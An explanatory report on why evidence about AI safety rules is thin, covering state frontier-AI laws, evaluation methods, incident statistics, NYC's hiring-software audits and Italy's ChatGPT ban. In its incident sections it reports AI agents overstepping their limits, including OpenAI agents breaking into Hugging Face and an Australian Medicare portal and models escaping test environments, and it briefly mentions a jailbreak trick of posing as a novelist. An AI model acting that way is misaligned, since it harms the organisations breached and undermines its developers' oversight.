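# Thin evidence on AI safety regulation, and the use of incentive models before rules are tested

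## What it takes to test a safety rule, and which AI rules exist

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official commitments that governments use to try to limit harm from AI systems. Most of it concerns the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. The usual measures are published safety plans, tests before release, outside audits and duties to report accidents. Nearly all of it is new. California's statute on frontier models, the oldest in the United States, took effect in January 2026, and others have not yet taken effect.

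Lawmakers are therefore choosing among rules whose effects nobody has had much time to measure. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) note that there is "little understanding of the efficacy of different regulatory approaches to AI safety", so they reason about incentives. Even without a record of what firms did under a rule, one can write down what each firm would gain and lose from its choices and work out how it would probably respond.

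The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, uses the term *evidence dilemma* for the choice between acting early on little evidence and waiting until it is too late to act well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that a hasty response can entrench policies that do not work, while delay can leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma assumes that waiting brings evidence, which is only partly true. Evidence about a risk can accumulate without regulation, but there is no evidence about a rule until some firms are subject to it and somebody records what they do. Ziosi considers California's law a partial solution because it requires developers to disclose their safety practices and lets government bodies check the claims, which gives later lawmakers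 more evidence.

### Risks, safeguards and rules

People debating AI regulation often treat three questions as one: whether a risk is real, whether a technical safeguard works, and whether a rule changes what firms do.

Incidents and laboratory tests help establish whether a risk is real. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, as Ziosi notes, and have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such cases are good evidence of danger, but they don't show which of two bills would reduce it.

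Whether a safeguard works is an engineering question. For example, developers build in defences against requests for help with weapons, and users look for ways round them. In CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project describes one trick, claiming to be writing a novel. A laboratory can test the defence by sending a few thousand disguised requests and counting the refusals, even in a country with no AI law.

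Testing a safety measure doesn't show whether requiring it changes what firms do. Suppose a statute requires a filter, and tests confirm that the filter stops 95% of disguised requests. The statute has still achieved nothing if every developer had already installed the filter for commercial reasons, and it has done harm if compliance drew engineers away from fixing a more dangerous flaw.

According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, Governor Kathy Hochul has launched the first AI testing programme run by an American state, at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. They will test advanced systems, study their risks and give officials the evidence, although they can study only what companies disclose publicly. Their work should help officials judge dangers and safeguards, but it is easily confused with testing a safety rule. Finding out whether New York's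 AI law makes developers more careful would take a different kind of study.

### Measuring a rule after it takes effect

That kind of study is an *ex post evaluation*. It compares what happened after a rule took effect with an estimate of what would have happened without it, and making that estimate is the hard part.

Take a town that lowers the speed limit on its main road. In the year before, 40 people were injured there; in the year after, 28. It is tempting to credit the new limit with 12 fewer injuries. But cars may have become safer that year, or the winter milder. So the evaluator looks for a *comparison group*, meaning similar places or firms that are not under the rule, and finds a neighbouring town with a similar road and the old limit. Injuries there fell from 40 to 34. Six of the 12 would probably have disappeared anyway, and the estimated effect of the limit is the other six.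 In symbols, with *Y* for the outcome:

effect = (*Y* after − *Y* before, under the rule) − (*Y* after − *Y* before, in the comparison group)

which here gives (28 − 40) − (34 − 40) = −6.

The calculation is reliable only if both towns would have followed the same trend without the rule, and if the rule doesn't affect the comparison group. For example, if impatient drivers switch to the neighbouring town's road and cause accidents there, that town's figures get worse and the speed limit looks more effective than it is.

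For an AI rule, *Y* might be the share of new models that outside experts test before release, or the number of serious incidents. The number of published safety plans would be easy to measure, and a law that requires plans will nearly always produce them, but that number would not show whether the models became safer, which is much harder to observe.

### Predicting a rule's effect beforehand

An *incentive model* is a simplified mathematical account of what each party gains and loses from its choices, used to predict how each will respond to a rule. Researchers solve most such models by finding an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no party would gain by changing only its own.

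For example, two cafés on one street each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both stay shut, each makes a weekly profit of 100. If only one opens, it takes some of its rival's customers and makes 120, while the rival makes 70. If both open, they split the trade, pay Sunday wages and make 90 each. Both opening is an equilibrium, because a café that closed on its own would drop from 90 to 70. Both staying shut is not, because either café could go from 100 to 120 by opening. So the model predicts that both will open, and each will earn less than if both had stayed shut.

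Now suppose the town fines cafés for opening on Sunday. A café gains 20 by opening, whether its rival is shut (120 against 100) or open (90 against 70). Any fine above 20 therefore closes both cafés, and any fine below 20 leaves both open with lower profits. This prediction is precise and requires no data on past fines, but it depends on having the right profit figures. If opening alone brought in 130, a fine of 25 would no longer keep both cafés shut, because either one could still net 105 by opening alone.

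Models of AI regulation follow the same steps with more elaborate pay-offs. The analyst lists the parties and their options, finds the equilibrium without the rule, changes the options or pay-offs as the rule would, and finds the new equilibrium. The difference between the two equilibria is the rule's predicted effect. Laufer and colleagues apply this method to a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, and predict that a weak safety rule can make the resulting AI less safe.

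Another model, of the race to build artificial general intelligence, describes a problem similar to the cafés'. In an account from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita concludes that AI firms may favour regulation for selfish reasons, because a constraint on everyone eases the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. This would explain why some executives call for stricter rules while they invest billions in the race. But that behaviour was already well known, and other explanations also fit it, such as a wish for good publicity. A correct prediction that could have turned out wrong would be stronger evidence for the model.

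### The main rules as of December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models: California (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). According to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), all three centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for finding and controlling severe risks. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument does not depend on any measurement of how transparency affects developers' conduct.

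The statutes target disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes, covers serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion. Illinois also sets its threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, and CBS News reports that the three state laws cover advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duties differ somewhat. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, and Connecticut requires only internal risk reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to Tam, in *United States*, a survey of American frontier-AI law by a Baker McKenzie lawyer. Such differences can matter, because disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American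 and foreign rules from a Washington policy institute.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. One part covers general-purpose models, and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents. Another part covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of the duties in that part were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

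Colorado's legislature delayed the state's 2024 AI Act until the end of June 2026, and the state then replaced it. The act faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the US Justice Department, but Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which is based on notices to the public, before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements. Nobody will now be able to measure what those requirements would have done.

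Firms can also respond to a rule before it takes effect. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as China's rules on human-like AI services approached. When firms move early, an evaluator whose baseline period starts just before the legal date will miss part of the rule's effect.

In early December 2026 the main rules stood as follows.

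| Rule | Main requirements | Date of effect | Enforcement so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reports | 2 August 2025 | Power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026 | The Act; Institute for Law & AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force | National Law Review |
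| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents | January 2026 | No confirmed penalty; state investigation of OpenAI is open | Tam; California Department of Justice |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration, published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force | Engadget |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency about catastrophic risk; yearly independent audits | Passed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | No audit due yet | CBS News; Tam |
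| Colorado AI Act | Notice-based duties in place of the 2024 Act's testing duties | Replacement signed on 14 May 2026 | The 2024 duties never applied | Broadband Breakfast |
| China, human-like AI services | Controls on AI that interacts as a person would | 15 July 2026 | Two large firms planned withdrawals beforehand | South China Morning Post |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal monitoring teams, external audits, oversight by a board committee | September 2026 | None possible: the pledge is voluntary | CBS News |

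We can learn little about a rule's enforcement from the date it took effect. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announces a subpoena in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. A subpoena is a demand for information, and the announcement refers to compliance with California laws in general, so it would be premature to count it as enforcement of SB 53. In Europe, even what firms must report is unclear. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain.

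California is building on its statute. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must register with the state from January 2029 and may not check their own earlier work. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce a firm's legal liability for harm. In November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. These are still proposals, and Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes them as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight.

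Congress could still override much of this. No comprehensive federal statute exists, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These areas cover nearly everything in the state frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since proposed a softer version, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. At a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard because conflicting state requirements burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended the states' role, arguing that they can try different approaches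 and give Congress examples to build on.

Fiefia's laboratories would need comparison groups, and for frontier models there are fewer of these than the number of states suggests. States that regulate local uses of AI differently can learn from one another, much as the two towns did. But a developer that tests a model more thoroughly to satisfy California is unlikely to train a separate, less tested one for Texas. California's rule would then affect Texas too, so Texas could not serve as the comparison group.

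## Why evidence on AI safety rules builds up slowly

The lack of a comparison group is one of several obstacles to measuring what a safety rule does. The rule must be in force and enforced, and some comparable firms must not be subject to it. Someone must measure an outcome and give researchers access to the data. The technology must also change slowly enough that researchers are comparing the same kind of product before and after the rule. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for frontier AI.

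### Rules that lapse and rules that nobody checks

Many AI rules never take effect. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, which would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that federal judges blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could deter parody and satire. They also count almost 150 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these give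 evaluators less material than the number suggests, because the subjects range from deepfakes to biased decision-making systems and only three states have passed laws on frontier models.

Even after a law takes effect, weak checks on compliance make disappointing results hard to interpret. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If accidents don't fall after a law requires a certain test, the test may be useless, or half the developers may have skipped it. A legislature would want to repeal a useless test but hire inspectors if firms were skipping a good one.

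Full compliance with SB 53 might mean little because the law holds companies to the commitments they publish. A developer with modest commitments can therefore obey it while doing very little. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

### Too few firms to compare

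Only a handful of companies build frontier models. Suppose there are six, and a government could run the ideal experiment by randomly choosing three to put under a rule. The strongest possible result would be that all three regulated firms turn out safer than all three of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three firms from six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the rule had no effect. Researchers normally also allow for the chance that a rule makes things worse, and the probability of an equally lopsided result in either direction is one in ten (author's own calculation). The usual statistical standard is one in 20, so no result from this experiment could meet it.

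Real rules aren't assigned to firms at random, so when a law applies only above a certain size, evaluators often compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, which tend to be similar. Utah's bill and the federal FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few developers are near that threshold, and those well below it sell different products to different customers. A developer near it might also train a slightly smaller model to avoid the duties, and its behavior would then no longer show how firms act without the rule.

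Foreign markets are of little use as a comparison, because the leading developers sell worldwide. The European Union's duties on general-purpose models began five months before California's law took effect. If developers' testing improved during 2026, an evaluator would have trouble telling which law caused the improvement.

Firms can also comply early, as ByteDance and Alibaba planned to do in China, and developers had plenty of warning of SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the approach behind the bill on 17 June 2025. On 9 July its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added disclosure duties for the largest companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The law took effect almost six months later. Starting the "before" period in early 2025 would keep early compliance out of it, but the comparison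 would then cover a longer period in which the models, the competition and public opinion also changed.

Some of the conduct began even earlier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. Developers made such commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, for example. Suppose that five of eight developers publish safety frameworks voluntarily, two more begin while the bill is going through the legislature, and the last begins on the day the law takes effect. Comparing the month before that day with the month after gives an effect of one firm, while comparing the year before the bill with the year after the law gives three. The true effect could be larger if some of the first five acted hoping to head off legislation, or smaller if customers had begun to demand frameworks anyway, and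 publication dates alone can't show whether either happened.

### What a single federal rule would do to the evidence

Differences between state laws can provide comparison groups, but Congress may remove those differences. If one federal rule displaced state laws (preemption), every American developer would have the same duties from the same day. Evaluators could still compare the years before and after the rule, or compare the US with other countries, but they would have no American firms outside the rule.

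Congress has so far declined to do this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration then tried other routes. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state ones. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act followed in July.

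On 19 November, after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Lori Trahan outlined her softer version of the bill. It uses "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November.

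A federal minimum that states could exceed would preserve some of the evidence, because evaluators could compare a state that demands audits with states that keep to the minimum. But every state would have at least the minimum, so evaluators could not compare it with having no rule.

For frontier models the loss would be limited, because developers rarely build a different model for each state. Local uses of AI offer better comparisons, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced leaves states free to regulate deployers (the businesses that put AI systems to use) and users, and to protect minors. The main loss for frontier models would be the staggered timing of state rules. States add different duties in different years, such as Illinois's audits from 2028, so an evaluator can compare the same developers before and after each addition. However, a federal law could create a single register of incidents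 with one definition and one deadline, which would be easier to study than several state registers.

### Counting rare accidents

Even with a good comparison group, serious accidents may be too rare to show whether a rule works. The author's own calculation below uses illustrative figures. Suppose serious AI incidents happen 4 times a year and a rule cuts them to 2. How long would an evaluator have to watch to distinguish the drop from chance?

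An evaluator can compare incidents in two periods of equal length, one before the rule and one after. If the rule did nothing, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If the rule halves incidents, the first period should have twice as many as the second, so a given incident has a 2/3 chance of falling in the first. To detect that effect, the evaluator needs enough incidents to tell a 2/3 chance from an even one.

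Researchers usually set two requirements. The test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the rule has no effect in either direction (a 5% two-sided test, which gives the figure 1.96 below). It should also detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power, which gives 0.84). The standard formula for the number of incidents, *n*, is then:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]²

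= [(0.98 + 0.40) ÷ 0.167]² ≈ 68

One year before the rule and one year after it together have 4 + 2 = 6 incidents, so collecting 68 takes 68 ÷ 6, or roughly 11 years on each side of the rule. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation requires a few more incidents.

A shorter study would probably not show whether the rule worked. With two years of data on each side, the evaluator would expect 8 incidents before the rule and 4 after. Twelve throws of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, so the drop could be due to chance.

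The answer depends heavily on how large the effect is and how common the incidents are:

| Incidents a year before the rule | Reduction | Incidents needed | Years on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Half | 68 | 11 |
| 4 | A quarter | 382 | 55 |
| 40 | Half | 68 | 1.1 |

Weak enforcement can reduce a rule's effect from that in the first row to that in the second. If a rule halves accidents at firms that obey it, but firms responsible for half the accidents ignore it, the total falls by only a quarter. Using a comparison group also lengthens the wait, because chance affects its figures too. If that group starts at the same rate of 4 accidents a year, the wait rises from 11 years to about 20.

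All these figures assume that incidents happen independently. AI incidents may not, because one flaw in a widely used model can cause several at once. An evaluator learns little more from ten incidents caused by one flaw than from a single incident, so the real wait could be longer.

The third row suggests that evidence could build up faster if researchers counted more common and less serious events. There seem to be enough of them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. However, a rule might reduce small escapes without making a catastrophe less likely, and small incidents are easy to miss.

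### Real incidents and recorded incidents

An incident enters the statistics only if somebody notices it and then discloses it. In symbols:

recorded incidents = real incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

An Australian case shows how much the last two terms matter. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

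OpenAI started looking for misbehaviour by its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It found the breach through a retrospective search of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff at the agency that runs the portal first saw the message the next day. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

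OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But an evaluator who counted that summer's incidents on 31 August, using what governments knew then, would have missed this one. It happened in June but was added to the record only after the Hugging Face attack and the search that followed. Without them, it might never have been counted.

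California's official count could also have missed the Medicare breach. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's earlier hack, and the Medicare breach, as CalMatters describes it, also falls well below that threshold. In September Newsom asked officials how to widen the reporting requirement to include loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The wider requirement would add more incidents to the count, and the monitoring would help developers notice them.

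A reporting law can therefore raise the number of recorded incidents while harm falls. Suppose there are 20 real incidents in the year before such a law, and developers detect 30% of them and disclose half of those, so 3 are recorded. After the law, developers take more care and real incidents drop to 10, but they now detect 80% and disclose three-quarters of those, so 6 are recorded. The official figure has doubled even though real incidents have halved, and opponents could cite the increase as proof that the law failed. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a law that scared developers out of searching their own records would lower the official figure even if harm had not fallen.

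A search like OpenAI's could be a partial remedy. Running the same search over records of what AI agents did before and after a rule took effect would hold the detection rate roughly constant. Developers would have to keep comparable records from both periods, and outside researchers would need access to them or to a trustworthy summary.

### Old data and new models

Researchers will have limited access to incident reports filed under SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Withholding details is reasonable, since a full account of a security flaw could help attackers. But if the summaries do not identify the developer, researchers cannot match an incident to that company's safety framework or check whether firms with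 stricter frameworks have fewer accidents.

The delay matters because developers release new models every few months. Suppose that a new generation arrives every six months, and a researcher needs a year to collect and analyse the summaries published in 2027. The findings would appear in 2028 and describe the models of 2026, by then about four generations old. The full study of 68 incidents, with its 11 years on each side, would span about 45 generations. Keith reports that at the December panel on state laws, Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and even a quick evaluation would take a good part of that time.

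Some findings would outlast the models. A duty to report incidents within 15 days depends mostly on managers and lawyers, who change more slowly than software, so evidence about it from 2026 might still be useful in 2030. Evidence about a required test for one danger would become outdated sooner. If a law required developers to check whether a chatbot gives advice on weapons, a study of that law would provide little evidence about agents that break into other companies' computers.

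The rules are also changing. California's November recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, came within eleven months of SB 53 taking effect. Revising a law that missed the summer's hacks may well be sensible. But if the legislature agrees, there will have been little time to observe the original law, and a wider definition of an incident will mean that later counts aren't comparable with the first ones.

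### What evaluators can measure sooner

Evidence may be less scarce than it sounds, because accidents are the slowest outcome to measure. A rule has to change what firms do before it can prevent accidents, and evaluators can observe that conduct much earlier. They can check whether a developer published a framework, compare its commitments with last year's, ask how much it spends on safety, and time how long it takes to report an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose some of this information before release, including their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part in them.

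Changes in developers' behavior can also be detected with far less data. Suppose that eight developers each release four models a year, and a rule raises the share that outside experts test from 40% to 80%. By the same standards as above, an evaluator would need about 23 releases from before the rule and 23 from after it, which is less than nine months of releases on each side (author's own calculation). Releases from one company tend to resemble each other, so the real requirement would be higher, but still a few years of releases at most.

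The link between conduct and harm is poorly understood for AI. In the town with the new speed limit, an evaluator could measure how fast people drive within a week, and decades of crash research would make them fairly confident that slower traffic means fewer injuries. Nobody has comparable data connecting safety frameworks to AI accidents. A longer framework might reflect better engineering or a larger legal department, and higher spending might go on tests that miss the main danger. Establishing which kinds of conduct prevent accidents requires accident data, which takes a long time to accumulate.

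Early measurements therefore give better evidence that a rule has failed than that it has worked. If outside testing rises after a law takes effect, the law may have made AI safer, provided the tests catch real dangers. If testing, spending and the content of the frameworks all stay the same, the law has probably prevented very few accidents, and researchers can conclude this without waiting 11 years.

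## What studies of AI rules already in force have found

Researchers have studied a few AI rules after they took effect, but none of the studies described here measures whether a rule reduced harm. A New York City law on hiring software has the longest record. Other researchers have studied Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and the promises AI companies made to the White House. California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice are newer and have so far produced mostly documents and few results.

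### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audits centre on the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains with an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so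 an employer can use a tool that scores 0.5 as long as it posts the result. The city was counting on publicity to let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would make employers want fairer ones.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, about as long as a determined applicant might spend, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

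Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the study can't establish that about 95% of them were breaking it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. For example, the law covers a company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and the interview and the CV 30% each, but not a company that uses the same software and weights all three equally. Nobody outside the two companies can see these weights, so outsiders can't tell which company the law covers.

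Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document:

- The employer doesn't use such software.
- It uses the software but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
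- It has an audit but is keeping the results back to limit its legal risk.
- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are lawful and others are not, but they all look the same to a student with a web browser.

The difficulty lies in the denominator of a simple fraction:

compliance rate = covered employers that posted an audit ÷ all covered employers

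Of the 267 employers in the study with openings in the city, 14 posted an audit. The compliance rate could be anything from 5%, if all 267 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 14 did (author's own calculation). Even the count of 14 is uncertain, because cautious firms sometimes comply with rules that don't apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

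A follow-up survey of the employers didn't settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This is a plausible way for the law to work, but whether it reduced discrimination depends on how biased the human recruiters who now sort applicants are, and the law does not require an audit of them.

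### Why the published audits look so good

In the published employer audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors of hiring software said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

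The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives plaintiffs evidence for such a lawsuit, so an employer's lawyers may reasonably advise it not to publish and to risk the fine.

This selective publishing can make the record very misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 employers commission audits and half of their tools fall below 0.8. If all 20 employers with good results publish and only one with a bad result does, then 20 of the 21 published audits, or 95%, look fair, when the true share is 50%. Wright and colleagues say that their data can't prove that employers withheld bad results. They did find one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

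Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Again, the gap isn't a rate of non-compliance, because not all tracking software makes the kind of decision the law covers.

Gerchick and colleagues also found a flaw in the audits. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the audits leave them out of the ratios. If the earlier example also included 20 men and 20 women who left the question blank, and the software advanced 10 of those men and none of those women, the full rates would be 60 in 120 for men and 40 in 120 for women. The true ratio would be 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. This example is not theirs, but they show that missing data on this scale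 could hide violations of the four-fifths rule in many real audits.

The ratios are also hard to track over time. The city keeps no central register of audits, and some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. Gerchick and colleagues had to save copies themselves.

### How the city enforced its law

Weak enforcement makes the low numbers even harder to interpret. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city agency in charge relied on complaints from the public, but when auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about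 hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. The agency therefore checked employers that had visibly tried to comply, and its review did not cover the majority, which had published no audits.

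The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had restricted it to acting on complaints. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because an applicant can complain only if she knows that software rejected her, suspects that the law covers it, and reaches the right office. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported.

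So the law may have achieved little because publishing impact ratios doesn't change what employers do, or because the city barely enforced it.

The next few years may help to show whether the employers that have posted no audits are covered by the law. In November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reported that the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with an early interest in algorithmic decisions. If the number of posted audits jumps when enforcement tightens while the law's wording stays the same, many of these employers were probably covered all along. If the number barely changes, their claims to be outside the law will be more believable. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. That study could produce useful data on the tools, but measuring how Local Law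 144 changed them is a separate task.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In Italy, unlike in New York, researchers could study a sudden rule with a usable comparison group. On Friday 31 March 2023 the country's data-protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, which stayed in place for about four weeks. Italians had no warning and so no time to adjust beforehand, and researchers could compare them with people in other European countries, who kept their access. GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code, records their activity by the hour, so researchers didn't need to wait for anyone to file a report.

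Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used those records to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in countries without a ban. They looked at two working days before the ban (27 and 28 March) and two after it (3 and 4 April). Their main measure was the release, a finished version of a program that its author publishes, because ChatGPT can help with the writing and debugging that a release requires. GitHub also records actions that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project. These actions are a good check on the method, because a fall in both kinds of activity would suggest that something other than the ban was reducing Italian programmers' work.

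On the working days before the ban, output in the two groups rose and fell in much the same way over the day. The comparison of the two towns in the speed-limit example needed the same condition. No gap opened on the Friday of the announcement or over the following weekend. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that weekend programmers may depend less on ChatGPT, or may work from home, where they can disguise their location more easily.

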